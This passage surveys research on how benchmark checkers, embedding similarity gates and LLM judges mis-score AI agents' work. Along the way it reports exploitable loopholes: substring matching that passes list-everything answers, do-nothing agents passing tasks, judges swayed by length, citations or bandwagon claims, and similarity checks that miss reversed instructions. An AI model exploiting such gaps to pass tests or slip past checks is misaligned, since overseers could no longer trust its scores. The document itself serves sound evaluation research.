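The same problem arises with computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs through the screen and produce less tidy outputs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' labels.

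Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrong verdicts. The checker rejected a task the agent had done in 16 of these, and the task was broken in the other seven.

| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a desktop computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
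| WebArena | Answer text, page address and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text, from the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The causes of misjudgment differ by benchmark. WebArena's string matching rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of five recommended books. OSWorld's checkers did not accept valid alternative solutions, and one task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that did not work and human-verification pages.

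WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, perhaps because business records have fixed fields with little room for variation. But with so few runs, a true error rate of 10% could produce the same result.

The overall figure is also less certain than its decimal place suggests. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of verdicts labelled wrong ranged from 7.7% for one language model to 20.2% for one group of people. These runs were harder than average because they included all the disagreements. When the models had no screenshots, one's count of wrongly rejected runs fell from 14 to 8 and the other's from 10 to 6. Because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, their audit can't show how often these benchmarks pass bad work.

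### WebArena's errors in both directions

The 15.3% is a share of recorded failures. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) instead report the share of successful runs that a checker rejects. They ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, in four configurations, and people reviewed every run that the checker had marked as failed. The reviewers changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements, and they gave more weight to the state of the website than to the agent's account.

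The review added between 9 and 14 successes per configuration, or 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The software had rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the successes that people confirmed. This share is larger than the percentage-point gain because the agents failed most tasks. The common causes of the wrong rejections were strict formatting rules, changes to the website that the final check missed, and incompatible final actions after the agent had reached a correct result.

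An automatic checker's errors can distort comparisons between settings. In one pair of runs, Gan and colleagues raised the agent's limit on actions from 15 to 25, and the automatic score fell from 49 tasks to 43. After human review the counts were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent drop came from the checker's errors.

The review could only raise scores, since nobody re-examined the passes. Zhu and colleagues looked for errors in the other direction when they applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions about task design, scoring and reporting, to ten benchmarks. They found problems with each of WebArena's ways of checking text:

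- Exact matching doesn't recognise other ways of phrasing the same answer.
- Substring matching passes any output that contains the reference. An agent can list everything on a page, and the right answer will be somewhere in the list.
- The LLM judge accepted a wrong sum. The task asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport, and the reference was 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose reference was "N/A".

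Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4–5.2%, while the human review found that it understates performance. Both can be true because the benchmark can reject well-formed work from a capable agent and also pass an agent that does nothing, and a single score combines both errors.

Under their checklist, a wrongly formatted answer is a genuine failure if the task stated the format. Some rejections that reviewers overturn may therefore be fair under the benchmark's rules, even if a user would have been happy with the answer.

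### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* audits all 812 tasks in the benchmark, clarifies ambiguous instructions and corrects checks that didn't fit their task. It replaces substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of answer, so the software can compare dates as dates and prices as prices. Agents return answers in a fixed JSON structure with a status code, and for tasks that change something, the software checks the website's backend state. With one baseline agent, the new version cut false rejections by about 11%.

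This approach makes the checks stricter and bases them on more information. The fixed answer format removes much of the guesswork in extracting answers, and each answer's type determines which differences the software ignores. Scoring no longer needs an LLM judge. ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* describes checks that use the agent's response and a recording of its network traffic.

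However, the network check still assumes that agents complete a task in a particular way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests Baya, an agent that works through websites' programming interfaces instead of clicking through pages. The check looks for a browser request, which is good evidence that a browser agent acted. But Baya can create the forum post that a task asks for without sending that request, so the check would count a completed task as a failure. Baya's developers kept the corrected instructions from *WebArena Verified* but used WebArena's older outcome checks for the affected tasks.

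### Runs that the software never graded

Even a sound comparison is useless if it doesn't run. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests models in several scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. On TAU-bench's airline tasks, HAL's general-purpose scaffold, Generalist, scored 13 points below Tool-Calling, a scaffold built for the benchmark. This gap, measured across nine models and the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference reads or changes the database, suggested that using a general-purpose agent greatly reduces accuracy.

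TAU-bench grades a conversation only after the agent uses a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a last message and quit, and the customer often didn't reply with the signal. In those cases, the software recorded a score of zero without comparing the databases. The software graded 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

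Liu graded the remaining conversations by replaying the agents' recorded actions under the benchmark's rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, leaving the two tied overall. The Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but many of the remaining gaps are too small to confirm with these samples.

Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks where the correct result is an unchanged database. The rule for passing these tasks is generous, since Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, which include requests the agent should refuse. The tie shows that the two scaffolds score alike under the same rule, but it is weaker evidence that the Generalist understood those requests. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%.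 All 23 of the newly passing conversations on these tasks contained the required change, so their original scores of zero were wrong.

Liu also found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 stored airline records. The grading software replays the reference actions through the environment the agent used, which adds them to the list of the agent's actions. In 58 records the agent had made no tool calls, yet the list showed the complete reference sequence. A later comparison of those records with the reference would pass an agent that had done nothing.

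Re-scoring stored runs can also introduce errors. In the successor benchmark, tau2-bench, the software decides how to rebuild the environment by comparing the agent's name with one expected name. Four files used a closely related name, so the software rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, a larger change than any caused by the wording of the agents' answers. The software printed warnings about individual calls but still produced a score.

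HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added notices, but left the published numbers unchanged. Liu proposes that leaderboards report the share of runs they graded, much as Xin reports coverage for maths checkers. A label such as "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have warned readers against the comparison.

### TimeWarp's strict checks

Strict checks can work well on web tasks designed with checking in mind. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) is a benchmark of 231 goals on encyclopedia, news and shopping sites, each in six designs that imitate different periods of the web. Strict checks score 229 of the goals, and an LLM judge scores the other two, which call for a subjective comparison. On runs from a GPT-5 agent, the strict checks and a GPT-5.1 judge agreed 99.87% of the time.

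The checks normalise accents, case, spacing and formatting marks before comparing text. They match whole words, so "10" doesn't match inside "100", and they can parse "thirteen" and "57.7 million" as numbers. For a yes-or-no question, a check can be limited to the first sentence so that a later explanation doesn't affect the verdict. If a check crashes, the software reports an error instead of recording a zero.

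Ishmam and Marino used language models to write the checks but not to run them. One model drafted each check, along with three correct sample answers and three that were nearly correct. Another model tried to find answers that the check would wrongly accept or reject, and the researchers reviewed the problems it raised. Software then confirmed that every check accepted the reference answer and the correct samples, and rejected the nearly correct samples and the answers to other tasks. The researchers also corrected five reference answers as a result of this work.

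TimeWarp's tasks made strict checking possible. The goals have little ambiguity, the websites' content doesn't change, and most answers are a short phrase, number or list. Checking a purchase would normally require looking at the shop's records, but TimeWarp's shop issues a confirmation code computed from the product and the chosen option. The agent reports this code, and the checker compares it with the reference, which can list several codes if several products are acceptable. The code doesn't show whether the agent made other purchases, though, so an agent that first bought the wrong item could still pass by then buying the right one and reporting its code.

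The 99.87% agreement also comes from an easy sample. The agent followed plans that people had refined, and the judge counted 757 of its 768 runs as successes, so a check that accepted everything would have agreed with the judge 98.57% of the time. The agreement figure is good evidence that the strict checks rarely reject correct answers on these tasks. Because the sample has only 11 failures, the figure is weak evidence of how often the checks accept wrong answers. The near-miss tests are better evidence of that.

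### Matching errors and specification errors

A wrong verdict is a matching error if a better comparison with the same reference would fix it, and a specification error if someone has to change the reference, the tests or the task. String matching's five rejections of WebArena answers in the audit by Dong and colleagues were matching errors, and so was the LLM judge's acceptance of 53 minutes for 63. The eight rejections of OSWorld solutions were specification errors because the checkers had no record of the other valid results. Those eight and the seven broken tasks bring specification errors to at least 15 of the 23 wrong verdicts.

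The faults in the two coding benchmarks are almost entirely in the specification. The tests ran the code and compared the results correctly, but they checked for the wrong things. An LLM judge might make up for a narrow test by accepting a function that does the same job as `get_annotation` under another name, but it would then be replacing the test's requirements with its own interpretation of the task.

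Some tasks don't fully specify what counts as a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues describe a database question that asks for the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns just one. Neither a strict nor a semantic comparison can establish which result the questioner wanted. HAL's ungraded conversations fit neither category, because the reference and the comparison rule existed but the software never applied them.

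A specification error can often be fixed by changing either the tests or the instructions. OpenAI's first audit used the name "wide tests" for tests of unmentioned features, which places the fault in the tests, but its second renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which places it in the instructions. For the SymPy task, the benchmark's developers could delete the tests for the two unmentioned problems or add those problems to the description. With either change, the same strict check would produce the correct result.

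## What do synonym lists and embeddings treat as the same?

A check that searches for a product under one name will miss it when the agent uses another, and better parsing can't fix this. Developers can list the other names in advance or have a model estimate whether two texts are close enough in meaning.

### Alias lists and ontologies

*WebChoreArena* uses GPT-4o to compare agents' answers with reference answers on 24 of its 532 tasks. Its developers checked those verdicts by hand for three models, and 70 of the 72 agreed with human judgment. In both disagreements, the reference answer used a product's official name and the agent used a common abbreviation. An alias list, a synonym list for names, could have matched the names in both cases with one entry per product, but only if someone had thought of the abbreviation beforehand.

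An ontology also records how its entries are related. WordNet, a database of English words, links words to their synonyms, their opposites and the broader categories they belong to. Treating a broader category as a synonym can make a true sentence false. In an example from *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), "Penguins can't fly" becomes "Birds can't fly". An ontology for the refund agent could record that a card refund and store credit are both forms of compensation without treating them as the same thing.

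Someone has to decide which names belong together, and many benchmarks rely on Wikidata, a public database that gives each entry a default name and a set of aliases. According to *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025), the default depends on language and culture and is sometimes debatable. For instance, the Czech and Croatian versions use translated film and book titles slightly more often than the originals.

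Other developers generate aliases by rule. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) describes a deliberately permissive rule that accepts the last word of a name. It correctly accepted "Scott" for "Ridley Scott", but also accepted "heart" for "Heart attack" and "school" for "High school".

Short aliases can cause false matches if the software looks for them anywhere in a text, since "Iran" also appears inside "Tirana". *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) found aliases of four characters or fewer in 15.68% of 169,615 training questions. Only 4.57% of the questions had more than one alias, so the lists could also miss correct answers that were worded differently.

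An entry in a synonym list can also be right in one context and wrong in another. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, 3.5% of 1,122 short names, including "Harris", could refer to more than one subject. These names affected 17% of the subjects.

Company names show the same problem. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) collected 13,716 pairs of companies in which one owns the other. In 55.0% of the pairs, the two separately registered companies had the same name after normalisation, and in 23.5% their names had no distinctive word in common. Someone adding up a group's spending would want to treat parent and subsidiary as one, but a payment gate that did so could approve a transfer to the wrong company.

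### Cosine similarity and its threshold

Embeddings need no list of names. The numbers in an embedding, often hundreds or thousands of them, describe the direction and length of an arrow. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two arrows u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The check accepts a pair if its similarity reaches a threshold, so this pair would pass at a threshold of 0.90 and fail at one of 0.97.

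The formula provides no basis for choosing a threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of nine such checks and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, uses 0.8 by default to decide whether an answer is correct.

Developers with labelled examples can measure the error rate at each similarity threshold. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) reports such rates for semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. In a test on 150,000 search queries with a threshold of 0.80, the cache reused an answer for 85.6% of requests, and 34.3% of all requests got a wrong answer from it. At 0.99, those shares fell to 10.9% and 1.37%.

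The error rate is higher when measured as a share of reused answers. About 40% of them were wrong at 0.80, and about 13% at 0.99. The real rates are probably lower, because a human check found that many very similar pairs were mislabeled. But some questions with similar wording do need different answers, such as how to pause a subscription and how to cancel it.

### Negations and swapped roles

To measure such mistakes, Li and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and altered one sentence in each pair to change its meaning. They then tested whether 29 embedding models placed the original sentence closer to its paraphrase than to the altered version. The table shows how often the models failed.

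| Change to the sentence | Altered version scored at least as close as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 30.96% |
| Negation added or removed | 29.17% |
| Roles swapped ("the tiger bites the snake") | 20.84% |
| A detail removed | 10.33% |
| A word replaced by a broader one | 8.69% |

These results date from early 2025 and cover mostly small models, so newer ones may do better. The scores also depend on how much wording the paraphrases share with the originals. Google's LaBSE scored 0.97 out of 1 on paraphrases that kept most of the original words and 0.54 on freer ones. The best model, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

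Frias points out that reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully can change nearly every word. A score that mostly tracks wording will therefore rank the reversal as the closer match. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with the embedding model SONAR. Two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

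Frias tested a deployed check meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The check used the embedding model nomic-embed-text-v1.5 and raised an alarm if the similarity between the two instructions fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm on any of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608, or on the 15 faithful rewrites.

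Raising the threshold would not have fixed the check. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, its success rate, averaged across changed and faithful rewrites, was at most 58%, where guessing would give 50%. In about 88% of comparisons on a separately written set of texts, a rewrite that weakened "must" to "should" scored closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did.

Embeddings contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest models, bge and mxbai, ranked the paraphrase closer to the original in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But real inputs aren't matched for shared words, and the deployed check performed no better than chance with mxbai. The test sets were small, came from one project and were labelled by one annotator, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

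### Numbers and identifiers

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question in 54% of cases, while guessing would give 50%.

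Results varied with how the number was written. The average was 62% for numbers such as 0.8 but exactly 50% for four-digit integers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 52.3% on these integers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reached 50.6%. The models also handled 8% and 0.08 differently, although the two are equal.

This test is harder than telling a $40 refund from a $400 one, because the model has to recognise which number satisfies a condition. Frias's rewrites are more like the refund case. In about 93% of comparisons on the separately written texts, a rewrite with a changed quantity or unit scored closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did.

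There seem to be no comparable error rates for order numbers, account numbers and other identifiers. The nearest evidence comes from *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), which tested caches on requests with the same structure but different details. Every answer reused by GPTCache, an embedding-based cache, was wrong. An exact-match cache reused none, so it saved no work but made no mistakes.

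### Why the order of comparison matters

Treating texts as the same normally implies an equivalence relation. Every text matches itself, a match holds in both directions, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The last property, transitivity, doesn't hold for similarity above a threshold.

Suppose three agents propose what to do about an order, and the threshold is 0.90:

- A: "Refund 40 dollars to the card."
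- B: "Refund 40 dollars."
- C: "Refund 40 dollars as store credit."

Suppose the similarity is 0.92 between A and B, 0.91 between B and C, and 0.83 between A and C. Then A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C.

Many systems group answers by comparing each new one with the first member of every existing group. If the largest group then wins a vote and its first member becomes the decision, the result depends on which proposal arrived first:

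| Order of arrival | Groups | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | {A, B} and {C} | Card refund, 2 votes to 1 |
| C, B, A | {C, B} and {A} | Store credit, 2 votes to 1 |
| B, A, C | {B, A, C} | Unspecified refund, 3 votes to 0 |

The proposals and scores are identical in all three rows. In the last row, the vote looks unanimous even though A and C contradict each other.

Another method links every pair that matches and treats each connected chain as one group. *HEDGE* (2025), a tool for detecting errors in answers about images, does this when it groups answers by entailment. The order no longer matters, but if A matches B and B matches C, then A and C end up together even if they don't match each other, and a long chain can connect answers with little in common. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a claim joins a group if it matches any one member, and the software has to break up the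 larger groups afterwards.

### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count two answers as the same only if each entails the other. They sample several answers to a question, group them by this rule and measure how widely the meanings vary. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c:

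Semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing. A high value suggests that the model is making up its answer, since the content changes from one attempt to the next.

Requiring entailment in both directions fixes the refund example. A and C both entail B, because a refund to the card and a refund as store credit are each refunds of 40 dollars. B entails neither, so all three proposals stay separate whatever their order. The rule also keeps "withhold" apart from "administer". Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, wrong answers had higher semantic entropy than right ones in 79% of comparisons, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the wording alone.

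True equivalence of meaning is transitive, and Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they compare a new answer with only one member of each group. But software has to estimate entailment with a classifier, in their case GPT-3.5, whose judgments need not be transitive, so the order of comparison can affect the groups. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar shortcut and explicitly states that it assumes transitivity.

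The rule can also be too strict for the question. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, one answer says a television service was launched in 1998 and two say it was launched on 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the answers form two groups. The entropy of these three answers is −(⅓ ln ⅓ + ⅔ ln ⅔) ≈ 0.64 instead of zero, and the method wrongly treats the model as uncertain.

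Extra detail also causes this problem in other work. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports near-maximum entropy for answers to a question about Australia's capital. Nearly all the answers named Canberra, but several added invented details, which raised the entropy. Extracting the short answer before grouping fixed this. Adding the question to each answer made the classifier miss entailment even between nearly identical answers, although the added context should help it interpret a bare "Paris".

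Later audits found mixed results on the groups' accuracy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a person's groupings of answers to questions that have several correct answers. Two-way entailment matched the person's groupings on 84% to 85% of pairs. Grouping by embeddings matched on 66% to 82%, depending mainly on the distance allowed, so a well-chosen setting came close to entailment.

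On short factual answers, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that 94% of the grouping was correct. Most of the errors separated refusals that meant the same thing. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 merged pairs and found that 8% clearly didn't belong together. In its tests, entailment was 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points worse than normalised exact matching at helping to detect wrong answers.

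Entailment classifiers also perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that they couldn't group program code meaningfully, and that grouping programs by what the programs do worked better. When Frias used one to detect changed instructions, it ranked changed and faithful rewrites correctly in 83% of comparisons on the project's own texts but only 53% on separately written ones.

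Even if answers were grouped perfectly by meaning, semantic entropy would measure how much they agree, not whether they are true. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on questions about common misconceptions, where models often repeat the same false answer. Semantic entropy ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones in only 58% of comparisons.

### Which outputs suit a list or a score

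Synonym lists work best for names. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026) tested two ways of adding tens of thousands of new aliases to a place-search system. When the aliases were added to an exact alias table, the top result was the right place 93.7% of the time, up from 2.2%. When they were added to the descriptions that the embedding model reads, it was right 64.4% of the time, up from 18.2%. The embeddings did better before the aliases were added, so they are more useful for names that nobody has listed yet.

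That makes embeddings a good way to find candidates for a synonym list. *Symphonym* (2026) describes a project that used name embeddings to find spelling variants of people's names. The project tried five ways of sorting the names into fixed groups, abandoned them all, and had people review ranked candidates instead.

For oversight, a synonym list is safe if it is closed, so that unlisted names don't pass, and if someone has reviewed each entry for the task. Each name should also refer to only one product or company, with ambiguous names such as "Harris" left out or sent to a person. Embedding similarity and entailment classifiers don't offer the same protection for amounts, permissions or negated instructions, where one changed digit or word can turn an allowed action into a forbidden one.

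A refund gate can combine these methods by checking each field separately. It could use a reviewed list to accept "reimbursement" for "refund", then compare the order number as text, the amount as a decimal and the currency as a code.

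## How does an LLM judge decide, and in which direction does it err?

Software can compare an order number or an amount with a reference because each has its own field. A requirement such as "explain the refund clearly" or "follow the returns policy" has no field, so developers often give it to an LLM judge. The judge can recognise wordings that nobody listed in advance, but it also has to settle every question its instructions leave open, and each time it adds an unwritten standard.

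### From the prompt to the verdict

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic kind of LLM judge as a function:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is the output under review, which may be a short answer or an agent's whole transcript with its tool results. C is the context that the developers put in the prompt, such as a reference answer, a policy or a rubric (a list of requirements). The judge's only other source of information is what it learned in training. If the transcript contains the agent's message "I've refunded your order" but no record from the payment system, the judge has to assume either that the refund went through or that it didn't.

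A judge with tools can look for the missing record. You et al. describe a loop in which the judge chooses a check, receives the result, and then either chooses another check or gives its verdict. This fills some gaps in the evidence, but the judge must also decide what to check and when to stop.

Rubrics also leave gaps that the judge must fill. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used to check research reports and the work of coding agents, one requirement at a time. Under the prompt for reports, the judge should answer "yes" if the report "adequately expresses the main content" of the requirement and "no" if it covers the requirement only partially, so the judge has to work out which part is the main content. The people who labelled the same reports had a more detailed guideline, under which a missing number,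 qualifier or step meant failure.

The coding prompt defines success as clearly following a requirement, and failure as clearly violating it or not following it when it applies. If the requirement is to ask before deleting files and the agent never deletes any, neither definition fits, but the judge still has to pick one.

Many developers also ask the judge for written reasoning. In the prompt for reports, the justification comes after the "yes" or "no", so it can't have influenced the verdict, although most of the models also reasoned before they replied. Scoring separate criteria doesn't guarantee a transparent verdict either. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), judges scored two answers on five criteria and then named a winner in a separate field, and the winner didn't have to be the answer with the higher total. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer,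 Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measured how well judges' scores on individual criteria predicted their overall scores. The part of the overall scores that the rubric's criteria didn't explain tended to be much larger than the effect of changing an answer's formatting.

Finally, software has to extract the verdict from the judge's reply. Inspect leaves an unreadable verdict unscored, whereas Peng and colleagues assigned a pass or fail at random, giving the agent's work an even chance of passing.

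### Partial satisfaction and requirement expansion

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs of an output and a requirement. The outputs included reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, and coding transcripts, which averaged about 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every pair. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs and settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

The study scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of satisfied requirements that a judge accepts and the share of unsatisfied ones that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on reports, at 94.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding, at 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, trained annotators averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as the annotators,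 though Peng and colleagues had already removed ambiguous requirements.

Partial satisfaction is one of the two main kinds of error found in the leading models' judgments. The judge treats evidence for part of a requirement as if it met the whole requirement. One rubric required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test (a statistical test) and industry diversification. The model Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. In another case, a report had to use only information from 2019 to 2023. Gemini passed it because the report as a whole was about those years, even though some of its evidence fell outside them.

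A judge makes the opposite mistake, requirement expansion, when it adds a condition that the rubric lacks. One answer correctly described GitHub's filters for suggestions that match public code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling the filters a necessary safeguard.

Some errors fit neither description well. One rubric required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user had written in English. Replying in the user's language is sensible in most conversations, but here it conflicted with the rubric.

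The same model could be strict on one kind of task and lenient on another. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional or inapplicable conditions as obligations, while Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were lenient, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

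Peng and colleagues also compared which items these three models got wrong. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. This suggests that combining several judges could help, because the others would often outvote one judge's mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a much gloomier result. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of these, the task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct label. Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated, using a coefficient φ that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same items. On the main dataset, φ averaged 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of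 independent votes for k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

As the number of judges k grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/φ, about 2.6, so no number of similarly correlated judges would match three independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two datasets, the vote did worse than the best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

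The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because an overlap of 20.6% isn't a correlation of 0.206. Peng and colleagues give no formula for overlap, but the usual one divides the number of errors two judges share by the number that either made. Suppose two judges each get 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10, and the overlap would be 10/190, or about 5%. An overlap of 20.6% requires about 34 shared errors, which gives a correlation (φ) of 0.27. An overlap of 16.1% gives about 0.20. If the study used this formula, the three strong judges shared many more errors than expected by chance, and together they were worth about two independent votes.

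The overlap also depends on how often the judges are wrong. If two independent judges each erred on a third of the items, close to the error rate on Kohli's main dataset, their errors would overlap by 20% by chance alone.

The tasks differ as well. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings that the models share. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Judges may also overlook different things in long agent transcripts. Peng and colleagues used newer models but never tested a mixed panel, and Kohli tested only classification and a choice between two answers, so neither result shows how well a mixed panel would judge agents' work.

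Choosing judges from different developers helped little in Kohli's tests. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a developer's models than across developers, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised φ to 0.456. Disagreement was more informative than agreement. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so a split vote is a good reason to send a case to a person.

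Taking the majority verdict from several calls to the same judge reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. If a judge is right with probability p on each call, a majority of three calls is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is about 0.90 for p = 0.8 but about 0.10 for p = 0.2. In the coding tests by Peng and colleagues, most of the six models gained between 2 and 5 points, nearly all of it within five votes, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes.

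### JudgeBiasBench

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench to measure a judge's bias separately from its errors of knowledge or reasoning. A judge that overlooks a wrong calculation has made such an error, whereas one that catches the mistake but misses it once someone adds an impressive citation is biased.

Their benchmark starts with pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. It then changes something irrelevant in favour of the worse answer. For example, a language model adds citations to the worse answer and removes them from the better one, or the prompt states that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. Where the change involved rewriting an answer or adding a personal detail, a stronger model checked that the better answer was still better. The benchmark then computes:

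bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before the change

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the change makes 8 of those 80 verdicts wrong, its rate is 10%. The table gives the rates for four of the 18 judges on six of the 12 biases.

| Bias | What changes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
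|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The worse answer becomes longer | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 66.0% |
| Authority | The worse answer cites authorities | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 28.2% |
| Beauty | The worse answer has better formatting | 22.1% | 17.6% | 13.7% | 41.1% |
| Bandwagon | The prompt claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 19.5% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 43.6% |
| Position | The worse answer comes first | 9.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 52.8% |
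| Race | The better answer opens with a statement of the writer's race | 12.7% | 13.7% | 25.5% | 21.7% |
| All twelve biases | | 10.2% | 11.8% | 12.3% | 35.2% |

Four models that developers had trained specifically to write judgments did no better, with overall rates between 23.9% and 42.4%. High accuracy on the unaltered pairs did not guarantee a low rate either. Two scoring models were both right on about 83% of those pairs, but their rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

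All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a better guide to the biases than to current models. The rate also counts only verdicts that changed from right to wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 384 of these, but another 291 verdicts changed from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to about 81.8%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to about 47.6%. Part of the sensitivity measured in the stronger judges is probably just instability.

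Soumik's results differ on position. Five judges given two identical answers showed almost no preference for either position. But a tie is the obvious verdict when the answers are identical. JudgeBiasBench swaps two different answers, and their order can more easily affect the verdict when the better answer isn't obvious.

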